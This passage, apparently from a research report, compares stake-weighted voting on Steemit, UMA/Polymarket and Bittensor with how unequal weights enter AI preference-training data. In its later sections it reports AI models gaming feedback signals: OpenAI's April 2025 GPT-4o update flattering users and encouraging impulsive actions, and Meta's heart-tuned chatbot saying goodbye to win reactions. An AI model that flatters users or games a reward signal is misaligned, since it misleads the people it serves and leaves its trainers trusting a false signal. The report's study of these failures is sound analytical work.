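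Li and Palanisamy looked for vote sales in 539 million operations by 1.12 million users between March 2016 and August 2018. They counted a payment as suspicious if its message contained only a link to one of the sender's recent posts and the recipient then voted for that post within seven days of its publication. About 2.9 million payments, or 16% of all transfers between users, fit this pattern. The busiest recipient received 113,068 of these payments and earned nearly $1 million.

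The 16% is a share of payments, not of votes. Users cast more than 21 million votes in August 2018 alone, so bought votes were a small minority by number. They could still have a large influence because sellers tended to have a lot of voting weight, which many rented from large holders. One lender earned more than $1.5 million in rent. The study would also have missed sales that people arranged in other ways, such as by paying outside the platform.

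Mishra, in *Decentralized Blockchain Governance and Collusion*, also used the platform's transaction records and found that authors who bought votes received rewards worth $29 a week more than other authors. The most productive authors gained most, while the least productive may have made no profit after paying for votes. As more authors bought votes, the overall quality of posts and the platform's market value fell. STEEM's price also moved with the wider cryptocurrency market, so vote-buying may explain only part of the fall in value.

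Steemit later tried to make honest voting more profitable. *A Review of Media Copyright Management using Blockchain Technologies* (2023) reports that voters could by then receive up to half of a post's reward. In the example above, this would raise the average return from voting for other people's posts to as much as 269 STEEM, but self-voting would still pay twice as much. In August 2019, Steemit also gave users a separate allowance of downvotes. Bot votes and payments to bots then fell significantly, but the lending of voting power to bots did not.

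### Coordinated downvotes

Downvotes let users take rewards away from bad or paid-for posts, but large holders could also use them against people they disliked. *Social media platform mirrors real world economics*, an article in Independent Australia, complained that a large holder could ruin a small user's reputation and that the victim could do little except beg other powerful accounts for help.

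*Exploring Downvoting in Blockchain-based Online Social Media Platforms* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) looked for abuse in four years of votes, up to March 2020. About 46% of the accounts that downvoted did so only once, while 3.6% cast more than 100 downvotes. Of these heavy users, 14% had names combining a word and a number, which suggested they belonged to a group of bots. Some groups followed a single leader in downvoting the same posts. About 9% of downvotes were between users who had downvoted each other, which might indicate retaliation.

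Sun and colleagues concluded that a few users may have abused downvotes but that abuse was not widespread. Downvoted posts covered much the same topics as other posts, so there was no sign of a campaign against a particular subject. But the six topics were broad, such as money or cryptocurrency, so this comparison could not detect attacks on individuals or opinions. The figures also count a large holder's highly damaging downvote the same as one that had almost no effect.

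### Whether weighting or payment was to blame

Payment seems to have harmed curation on Steemit more than unequal stakes did. In the simulations by Kiayias and colleagues, self-promotion spoiled the ranking even though everyone had equal stakes. In TCRParty, voters had very unequal stakes but no money to gain, and the list stayed on topic. This comparison is only suggestive, since one case is a simulation and the other was a small game among enthusiasts.

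Weighting still made the problem worse. It moved rankings toward the tastes of large holders even when they voted honestly, and it gave them enough influence to profit from renting it out. Switching to one vote per account would not have solved this, because people could have opened more accounts. However, Li and Palanisamy found that many authors who earned more than $10 held very few tokens, although above that level higher earners typically held more. A high rank on Steemit could therefore mean that many people liked a post, that a few large holders liked it, or that its author had paid for votes, and readers could not easily tell which.

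Raters in preference training usually receive the same pay whichever answer they choose, so they have no equivalent of self-voting. Their position would be closer to that of voters in registries if a developer paid them a bonus for agreeing with the majority. A rater who noticed that 70% of colleagues preferred the longer answer could then choose it and collect the bonus 70% of the time without reading either answer. The reward model would learn what raters expected of one another, and collecting more judgments would not correct the error.

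## Stake-weighted rulings on disputed facts and AI outputs

Some token holders vote on whether something happened or how good an AI system's output is, questions closer to those that raters face. Holders of a token called UMA rule on disputed bets at Polymarket, a large prediction market. Bittensor, a network that pays people for running AI models, weights the scores of the models' outputs by stake. Most UMA rulings look reasonable, but a few wallets can decide a close one. In both systems, the vote also determines what counts as correct, so the records show who disagreed with the majority but not whether the majority was wrong.

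### How UMA settles a disputed bet

On Polymarket, people trade "Yes" and "No" shares in future events. A share pays $1 if it turns out right and nothing otherwise. Each market has a written rule that defines the event, but someone still has to decide whether what happened fits the rule. Kalshi, a rival, makes these decisions itself. According to *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), Polymarket handed its decisions to UMA in 2022, which strengthened its argument that it was a decentralized system outside the reach of the US futures regulator.

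Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*. A participant proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects, the outcome becomes final after a waiting period, which *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives as two hours to two days. A challenger must post an equal bond. After a second challenge, the question goes to UMA's token holders, who have 48 to 96 hours to vote, with one vote per staked token. An answer needs 65% of the votes to win. As in the registries, ballots stay secret until voting closes. Voters who chose a losing answer then lose part of their stake to those who chose the winning one.

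Voters can also rule that a proposal came too early, which leaves the market open for a later one. In October 2026, *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, still described UMA votes as the way to settle disputes. *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reports that Polymarket was testing a redesign that month with "modular oracles", which might allow other ways to settle disputes.

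### What deters a false ruling

The penalty deters people from voting for a false answer only if they expect that answer to lose. If losing voters forfeit 1% of their stake, a holder with $1 million in tokens risks $10,000 by voting for a false answer. If they also have a bet that pays $100,000 under that answer, and their votes make it 20 percentage points more likely to win, voting for it raises the bet's expected payout by $20,000. If the false answer wins, they also collect part of the honest voters' stake.

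UMA's other protection is the cost of controlling the vote. In May 2026 all UMA tokens were worth about $46 million, so 65% of them would have cost about $30 million at the market price. Controlling a vote would cost less if many holders had not staked their tokens. Using the stake available at the time of each dispute, Liu and colleagues found that 24 of 3,029 disputed markets had more money at risk than the value of the stake needed to control the vote.

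That is less than 1% of disputes, and an attacker could win the full amount only by owning every share on the false side. But the comparison also overstates the cost of an attack. Large holders already own their tokens, and attackers who win the vote keep theirs. Their risk is that the token's price will fall, which deters them less as bets get larger. If a scandal cut the price by 10%, someone with a tenth of all tokens would lose about $460,000, whether the false ruling had earned them $50,000 or $5 million.

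### Who votes, and what they have bet

*SoK*, a survey of prediction markets by Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), found that the top five UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 more than 65%. These figures imply that six or seven wallets held a majority, compared with two delegates in the median DAO. UMA is therefore less concentrated than most DAOs, but its top five wallets could still block any ruling by voting together, since blocking takes only a little over 35% of the votes. In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. A press investigation by Nicole and Pogkas the same month, *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions*, counted nine wallets with effective control.

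Osipovich and Kessler (2026) reported in the Journal's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* that nothing stops these voters from ruling on their own bets. The newspaper linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. According to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*, the Journal also found a voter with money on the result in nearly one in five disputes over the past year, or more than 300.

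Barron's found a much higher rate in a random sample of 50 markets that UMA voters had settled over a recent four-month period (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). In 36 of them, or 72%, at least one voter had an active bet on the market.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the true rate implied by a random sample of this size is roughly 58% to 83%. A recent rise in conflicts of interest doesn't fully explain it either. Devor counted 354 UMA votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026. If 72% of those involved an interested voter, there would have been about 255 cases in that month alone, nearly the Journal's total for a whole year. The two newspapers probably differed in how they matched wallets to betting accounts, or in which bets they counted. Both could have missed people who bet from an account with no visible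 link to their voting wallet, so the true rate is probably higher than one in five.

In all 36 markets that Barron's identified, the voters with bets voted for the outcome they had bet on. This is weak evidence of dishonesty, because someone who sincerely believes the answer is "No" will both bet on "No" and vote for it. A better test would compare their votes with those of equally well-informed voters without bets on the same disputes.

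UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome. A voter known as Scout defended voting on his own bets by arguing that people without a bet know too little to judge. Bettors do have a reason to study the rules closely, but they also have a reason to prefer one reading of them. Raters in preference training rarely have such a direct interest, but they would if they judged answers that recommended their employer's products.

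Counting votes can also understate a large holder's influence. Polymarket had a market with about $12 million in bets on whether President Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On March 29 the odds of "Yes" reached 96.5% without any new news reports, apparently because someone with about 10% of the votes had announced a "Yes" vote in UMA's chat forum. Polymarket then stated that credible reports did not agree that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and "No" won. Two voters with bets on "No" had voted for it, but Polymarket's statement probably affected the result far more than their votes did.

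### The Ukraine minerals ruling

The best-known failure came in March 2025, in a market with about $7 million in trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues recount that someone proposed "Yes" even though the two countries had not reached an agreement that met the market's rule. Other participants challenged the proposal. The evidence was public, and the correct ruling was that the proposal had come too early, but the vote went to "Yes", which made the "No" shares worthless.

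Polymarket blamed a large UMA holder and called the attack "unprecedented". Such an attack can be very profitable because shares in an outcome that looks false are cheap. Someone who bought 100,000 shares at 5 cents each would pay $5,000 and receive $100,000 if the vote chose that outcome.

A single holder probably couldn't have forced the ruling. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, the top five wallets combined fell well short of 65%, so if holdings were similar in March 2025, other people must have voted "Yes" too. Rahman and colleagues suggest that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth once large holders have visibly backed a false answer, because they expect to lose stake if the large holders win. Some voters may instead have misread the rule or thought that a deal was close enough, and their votes would look the same.

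### How often rulings go wrong

Polymarket told Barron's that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote over the previous 12 months. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* gives a dispute rate of about 1.5% for UMA proposals. That rate is higher partly because one challenge isn't enough to trigger a vote.

Disputes are less rare when measured by trading volume than by number of markets. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputed markets among 140,582 in October 2025, or 0.4%. Those 558 had $972 million in trading volume. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) puts the total wagered on Polymarket by mid-March 2026 at $54.4 billion, so the disputed share would be about 1.8%. The two totals come from different dates and may not measure volume in the same way,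 but they suggest that disputed markets tend to be large. Disputes are also becoming more common. Chepkova reported more than 1,150 in the first four and a half months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

Most of the questions that reach a vote seem to be routine. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA rulings made before June 2026:

| Ruling | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Too early | 54% |
| Yes | 25% |
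| No | 19% |
| Unknown | 2% |

A premature proposal may be a simple mistake rather than an attempt to cheat, and the vote then corrects it. However, this classification relies on the voters' own rulings. If they wrongly ruled that a proposal was too early, their ruling would still count as a routine correction, and the Ukraine case counts as an ordinary "Yes".

Wen and colleagues sought a more independent check by asking five language models to judge 259 disputed markets that had reached a final result. The models were told to search the web and apply Polymarket's rules, and were supposed to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its most common answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA in 232 cases, or 89.6%. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed almost as often, while two versions of GPT-4o agreed in 78% and 71% of cases.

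The models had no tokens and no bets, so their agreement with the rulings is decent evidence that most rulings follow from public information rather than from who holds the tokens. If large holders routinely imposed false answers, the rulings would be unlikely to match an outsider's answers nine times out of ten. The result also fits the finding that many disputes are routine. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by the blockchain company Chainlink in which language models scored 89.3% on 1,660 Polymarket questions, so disputed questions may not have been much harder for models than ordinary ones.

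Wen and colleagues treated every UMA ruling as correct, so they counted all 27 disagreements as DeepSeek's errors. Any of these could have been UMA's mistake instead, so the 89.6% agreement rate does not measure the accuracy of UMA's rulings. The true share of false rulings could be 1% or 10%, and even 1% could be costly if false rulings were concentrated in the markets where large holders had the most to gain.

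A model could also have agreed with a false ruling for the same reasons the voters did. Web searches can turn up betting odds, traders' arguments and Polymarket's statements, all of which may point to the coming ruling whether or not it is correct. In the Trump–Xi market, the odds followed a voter's announcement rather than any news about a call. Wen and colleagues also don't report what score a model would have earned by always answering "No". A stronger test would give several independent experts the evidence, without the odds or the debate, and compare their answers with UMA's.

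Some questions don't have a clear right answer. In 2025 a market with more than $200 million in trading volume depended on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit. He had appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and UMA's voters ruled "No". *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that a June 2026 market on peace with Iran depended on the word "permanent". Another dispute arose because the company Strategy sold bitcoin before a market's deadline but disclosed the sale afterward. UMA's voters ruled "No", and one trader complained that the voters had been forced to ratify Polymarket's interpretation of the rules, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*.

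Liu and colleagues point out that penalizing voters for a "wrong" answer makes little sense when reasonable people read the rule differently. Disputes like these most resemble preference training, where two careful raters can disagree about which answer is better without either being wrong.

### How Bittensor scores AI outputs

Bittensor uses stake-weighted voting to score the work of AI models. The network consists of subnets, each devoted to one task, such as generating text or images. Miners run models that do the task, and validators score the results. The software regularly combines the scores and pays out newly created tokens, called TAO. Miners receive 41%, validators and the people who lend them stake another 41%, and the subnet's creator 18%.

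Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, set out the formulas. The software first calculates a ceiling for each miner, which is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded. This is a stake-weighted median. It then clips any higher score down to the ceiling. For example, suppose three validators score the same miner:

| Validator | Share of stake | Score | Score after clipping |
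|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 35% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 25% | 0.9 | 0.3 |

B and C together have 60% of the stake and both gave at least 0.3, while only C went higher, so the ceiling is 0.3. The miner's total is the sum of each validator's stake times their clipped score:

0.40 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.26

Without clipping, it would be 0.41. The miner's share of the miners' reward is this total divided by the sum of all miners' totals.

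Clipping stops someone with a small stake from enriching a friend with an inflated score. It also reduces the score given by a validator who tested the miner more carefully and was the first to notice that its work was excellent. It doesn't protect against someone with most of the stake. If A had 60%, the ceiling would fall to 0.2, and B's and C's higher scores would count as 0.2. Clipping leaves unusually low scores unchanged, so a large validator can lower a miner's combined score even without a majority.

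Validators also earn less if they give scores above the ceiling. The software first lowers any excessive score some or all of the way to the ceiling, then splits the validators' reward for each miner in proportion to stake times score. C would get 55% of the reward for this miner with no penalty and 29% with the full penalty. In practice the software averages these shares over time, so one unusual score has less effect than a lasting disagreement.

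This resembles preference training more closely than a UMA vote does, because validators judge AI outputs and can give them different scores. The scores determine payments and don't train a model directly, but they give miners a financial reason to adjust their models to please the validators with the most stake.

### Who holds Bittensor's stake

Lui and Sun collected 6,664,830 daily records of participants' stakes, rewards and scores from March 2023 to February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. The top 1% held less than half in only three subnets.

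That figure makes the voting look more concentrated than it was. Most wallets belonged to miners, who don't score anyone, and the dataset averages at least 1,900 wallets per subnet, so the top 1% is about 19 wallets. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%. The validators' median HHI was 0.06, equivalent to about 17 equal voters, compared with four in the median DAO. Subnets with more participants tended to be less concentrated, unlike the DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues studied. But some people may have controlled several wallets, and in the most concentrated subnet, voting among validators was about as concentrated as it would be with two equal voters.

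Lui and Sun also measured the correlations between stake, reward and performance within each subnet. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | About 0 |

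They conclude that stake determines rewards much more than quality does, and they propose changing the payment formulas and capping stake. The strong link between stake and reward is expected for validators, because the formula multiplies their scores by their stake. The link is harder to interpret for miners, because the formula includes the validators' stake but not the miner's own. Miners' stake may not have earned them their rewards, since successful miners could have built up more TAO because the network had paid them more.

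A more basic problem is that the performance figures measure agreement rather than quality. A validator's performance is how closely their scores match the median, and a miner's reflects how much validators agree about that miner. A validator would therefore look excellent if they copied everyone else's scores, while a miner could look poor because validators disagreed about outstanding work. The low correlation between performance and reward doesn't prove that Bittensor underpaid good work, and a high one wouldn't have proved that it paid for quality. To find out, researchers would have to test the miners' outputs against a standard that the validators hadn't set.

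Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, a competing decentralized AI project, which gives them a reason to look for faults, although the underlying records are public. Their data end the day before a major redesign in February 2025. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new tokens among the subnets. The redesign based the division on the stake in each subnet instead. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the network had grown to 128 subnets with up to 256 participants each, while the division of rewards within each subnet had not changed. Stake may now be more or less concentrated than in Lui and Sun's data.

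### Votes that define the right answer

As Hochgürtel notes in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, UMA states that the "correct vote is determined by majority consensus". Under this rule, the holders who voted "Yes" in the Ukraine case were correct, and those who followed the evidence were wrong and owed a penalty. Anyone who used UMA's records to measure voters' accuracy would give the winning side a perfect score for that dispute. If UMA then gave more weight to voters who scored as accurate, as the formula for the best weights recommends, the people responsible for the error would gain influence over later rulings.

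Preference training has the same weakness, because the raters' judgments define what the reward model should learn. Developers often test a reward model on comparisons held out of training, but if those comparisons come from the same raters with the same weights, the test only measures how well the model has learned the pool's weighted preferences. In the earlier example of 100 raters, a reward model that preferred B would score worse on such a test than one that preferred A, even though most of the raters prefer B. Testing on raters left out of training, as Ouyang and colleagues did, can reveal unusual tastes among a few raters, but not a bias that the whole pool shares.

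People outside UMA could see that the Ukraine ruling was false because they could check whether a deal existed. Polymarket has sometimes relied on such evidence itself, as when it refunded traders in another dispute after announcing that UMA "got this resolution wrong". Developers have no such evidence on questions of taste. They can only ask more people, and they must decide whom to ask and how much each opinion should count.

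## Where unequal weights enter feedback pipelines

No major AI developer appears to weight feedback by payment or stake. The current data policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't mention such a rule, but they also give little detail about how the companies combine feedback. Unequal weights arise anyway, because developers decide whom to hire, how much work each person does, whose work to reject and which customers' data to use. These weights are only loosely related to wealth, and some probably give wealthier people less influence.

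### Who gets into the pool

People who never become raters have a weight of zero, so recruitment matters more than any later adjustment. The contractors for *WebGPT* usually had at least an undergraduate degree, because the work was difficult, and each did a paid trial of a few hours. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to find contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. These requirements are sensible but may favor people who already see harm the way the developer does.

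Wages probably keep most wealthy people out of paid feedback work, since a rate that attracts a student or someone between jobs is unlikely to attract a surgeon. Volunteer projects attract people with free time and enthusiasm. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a public dataset that volunteers wrote and rated. Most of the 270 volunteers who answered a survey were men, though their education levels varied widely. The organizers advertised the survey on the project's Discord server and expected the most active contributors to answer, so the results may not be typical of all the volunteers.

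Quotas can also create unequal weights. In MultiPref, a public dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025), two experts with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each comparison. Experts therefore supply half of the judgments, however few of them there are. If experts made up a quarter of the 227 raters, each would count about three times as much as each crowdworker.

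### How volume becomes weight

An ordinary training loss weights each comparison equally, so a rater who supplies 2,000 comparisons counts 100 times as much as one who supplies 20. If one rater supplies 2,000 comparisons and 99 others supply 20 each, all covering similar material, that one rater accounts for about half the total weight. A developer can leave the loss as it is or give raters equal weight by dividing each rater's terms by the number of comparisons that rater supplied.

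| | Ordinary loss | Loss divided by each rater's total |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest rater's share of the weight | 50.3% | 1% |
| Effective number of raters | 3.9 | 100 |
| Effective number of comparisons | 3,980 | 2,020 |

With the ordinary loss, the busiest rater can outvote the other 99 combined, and the pool is about as concentrated as the median DAO. Dividing each judgment's weight by the number of judgments its rater made fixes this but wastes data. Each judgment from the busiest rater then counts a hundredth as much as one from anyone else, so if all 100 people want the same thing, the typical sampling error rises by about 40%. The decision to adjust therefore depends on whether the developer thinks raters disagree by mistake or because they have different preferences.

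Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how a rater's share of the labels affects the trained model. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. In the extreme case where raters never choose against their own preferences and each rater's share of the labels is the same for every question, the model has the same effect on people, on average, as picking one rater at random, in proportion to labels supplied, and doing what that rater wants. Someone who supplied 30% of the labels would be picked 30% of the time. This result applies to a model that reproduces the raters' choice probabilities. As the earlier examples showed, further tuning can turn a modest majority of the weight into nearly all of the output.

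Few developers decide these shares deliberately. Bai and colleagues report that workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, generated data much more rapidly than others and accounted for about 80% of the datasets. Working quickly gave them more say. Comparisons for *WebGPT* took about ten minutes each, so 2,000 of them would take about eight weeks of full-time work, while 20 would take an afternoon. The people most willing to do eight weeks of this work are probably those who most need the pay, so people with less money may have more influence in a paid pool.

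Public datasets seldom make it easy to check how unequally judgments are spread across raters. MultiPref has about 173 judgments per rater on average, after *ResponseRank* removed long texts, but the average doesn't show how much more the busiest raters contributed than the rest. When *ResponseRank* needed a smaller training set, it added one rater's comparisons at a time instead of drawing comparisons at random, because it considered it unrealistic for each rater to have only one or a few. With this method, a tenth of the data would come from roughly 23 people, whereas a random tenth could include almost all 227.

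The PRISM dataset, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), comes much closer to equal shares. Its 1,500 participants from 75 countries could each hold up to six conversations with language models, which limited how much any one person could contribute. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that many other datasets don't reliably identify raters. Without that information, nobody outside the developer can measure or correct each rater's share.

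### What quality control removes

Developers reject some work because careless raters add noise. They often test whether a rater agrees with the research team, which gives the team's opinions extra weight. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trained separate models of helpfulness and harmlessness, checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if the researchers agreed with at least 90% of the checked labels. *BeaverTails* (2023), a related safety dataset with 70 full-time crowdworkers, used the same threshold.

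This rule can magnify a small difference between raters. If the team checks 100 labels per batch, a rater who agrees with the team 95% of the time passes 99% of these checks, while one who agrees 85% of the time passes only 10%. If the team discarded every failed batch, the first rater would have about ten times the weight of the second. If the second rater redid failed batches instead, they would have a strong reason to guess what the team wanted.

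*Safe RLHF* acknowledges this danger, saying that demanding complete agreement would be unrealistic and too expensive, and would risk adding the researchers' own biases. Agreement can also improve because crowdworkers understand the task better. This probably explains why agreement in *BeaverTails*' quality checks rose by about 15% after it replaced an overly simple definition of harm.

Bai and colleagues did not filter their workers by agreement, although they banned a few who supplied very poor data. They later found that workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. A worker with that rate would almost never have had a batch accepted under a 90% agreement rule. *WebGPT* reported 74% agreement between researchers and contractors, and 73% among contractors. A strict agreement rule would therefore reject a lot of careful work on open-ended questions.

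Filters can also work without the researchers' opinions. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes learning from ordinary users who choose between two answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker one. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while those who click at random should choose each about equally. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from this pattern and removes judgments that look unreliable. It could also remove the judgments of someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers.

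Discarding ties also gives raters unequal weight. In the MultiPref data, 26% of judgments were ties, which *ResponseRank* left out of training. A rater who calls half of their pairs ties therefore has half the influence of one who judges as many pairs but always picks a side.

None of these checks would catch a bias that all raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, though they offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured the effect. If the errors of each pair of raters had a correlation of 0.1, 100 raters would be only as precise as about nine independent ones.

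### Which customers' data reaches training

Paying for an AI service often keeps a customer's data out of training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* set out the rules for individuals. Each company has separate rules for businesses.

| Company | Individuals' chats | Individuals' ratings | Business customers |
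|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May be used unless the user opts out | May be used with the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Excluded unless the organization opts in |
| Anthropic | Used if the user allows it or if flagged for safety review | May be used with the whole conversation | Chats excluded by default, but ratings may be used |
| Google | Used while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | May be used even when the setting is off, with up to 24 hours of chats | Chats excluded without permission; ratings do not train the models behind Workspace |

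An ordinary chat isn't a preference judgment, and these policies don't specify which stage of training uses chats. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is much closer to a preference judgment. Rating an answer can also bring a conversation into training that the user's settings would otherwise have kept out, so people who rate answers have a say that equally frequent users who never rate them don't have.

Anthropic applies the same policy to its free and paid consumer plans, and OpenAI's policy for individuals doesn't distinguish between free and paid users either. Subscribers could still have more influence if they use the service more. If 5% of users paid and chatted ten times as often as everyone else, they would supply about a third of the chats.

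For software developers, payment has the opposite effect. According to Google's *Billing* page, users of its programming interface can keep their prompts from being used to improve Google's products by linking a billing account and prepaying at least $5. This minimum is so low that it separates professional users from casual ones more than rich from poor. Business exclusions have a larger effect, because they remove most workplace use of these systems from the data unless the employer decides otherwise.

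Organizations can also control their members' ratings. Anthropic lets the owner of a Team or Enterprise account switch off the rating buttons, which removes every member's feedback. OpenAI lets organizations opt in to sharing feedback, evaluations and other data. A few companies could therefore supply much of the data on business tasks, though OpenAI does not publish how many opt in.

Privacy protections make it harder to correct for some users submitting more ratings than others. Anthropic separates ratings from user IDs before using them and does not combine them with the user's other conversations. This protects people who rate sensitive chats, but unless Anthropic counts each user's ratings first, it can't tell whether 500 ratings came from one user or from 500.

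### Training on love reactions

Meta's paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how a model was trained on users' reactions. The researchers used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose it partly because it predicted whether new users would stay. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week.

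People gave hearts to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The team assembled a million examples, increased the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get one. This gave each message with a heart about 111 times the weight, relative to other messages, that it had in ordinary traffic. The extra weight should not by itself change which answers score higher, because in an ideal fit it raises the log-odds of every answer by the same amount. Differences between people who give hearts and those who don't are more likely to matter.

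The team then used three reward models to tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward models for helpfulness and safety had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight on the third, for hearts, varied. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the resulting models, and each model answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
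|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. Those 100,000 messages would also include roughly 2,100 more that said "bye". People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye even when the user wanted to continue. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

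The 9.7% gain is less certain. Meta estimates that the true figure is between about 0.7% and 19%, but this assumes that every prompt is independent. One user can send many prompts, and users differ in how readily they give hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

Han and colleagues do not report the age, income or country of the people who gave hearts, but they do report that hearts were most common in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. The tuned models gained most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. People who use a chatbot to fix spreadsheets probably gave few of the hearts, but the tuned model's replies to them could become more cheerful too.

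Users who react often can outvote users who rarely react. Suppose 10% of users give hearts to 1.2% of warm replies and 0.8% of plain ones. The other 90% prefer plain replies but give hearts to only 0.01% of them and to no warm ones. Overall, warm replies get hearts 0.12% of the time and plain replies about 0.09%. A model trained on hearts would favor warm replies even though 90% of users prefer plain ones.

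The reward model also tended to score appropriate refusals low, because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. Filtering the data helped only slightly, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counter this. The weights on the three reward models therefore determined how much the reacting users' preferences counted relative to the judgments of Meta's annotators.

### Ratings, praise and complaints

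In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse because it can favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

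A small user trial had not revealed the problem because the users seemed to like the new model. Testing a reward model on judgments from the raters who trained it has the same weakness. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' positive response.

Developers can also look for feedback in what users write in their chats. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines two collections of chat logs and finds that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In logs from a website where visitors compare models, many of the praised requests were attempts to get around safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. But in WildChat, which better reflects everyday use, praised requests had the highest average quality. The value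 of praise as a signal therefore depends heavily on who is using the service and why.

Complaints look more useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve the answers with and without simulated feedback. A large model fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it, while a small model fixed 43% without it and 78% with it. Real complaints also seemed to help, but this result is less certain because a model judged whether each complaint had been resolved, and its judgments on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's.

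Many complaints, however, express one person's needs. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to identify which complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it selected 47.9%. A human reviewer accepted 86% of a sample of its decisions. A developer who trained on all complaints without this step would give extra weight to people who voice unusual requirements and little weight to people who quietly accept an answer.

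### Proposals to let money set the weights

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Duetting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction in which bidders openly pay for influence over a text, such as an advertisement. Each bidder has a language model that represents its preferences for the text, and the auction combines the models' predictions one word or word fragment at a time. One rule averages the predictions, weighted by bids.

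Suppose an airline bids $3 and a hotel bids $1. The airline's model gives the word "flights" an 80% chance of coming next, and the hotel's gives it 10%. Weighted by bid, the combined chance is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 10% = 62.5%. If the airline doubled its bid, the chance would rise to 70%. The payment rule is based on the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid. The auction affects only the text that bidders pay for, not the underlying models.

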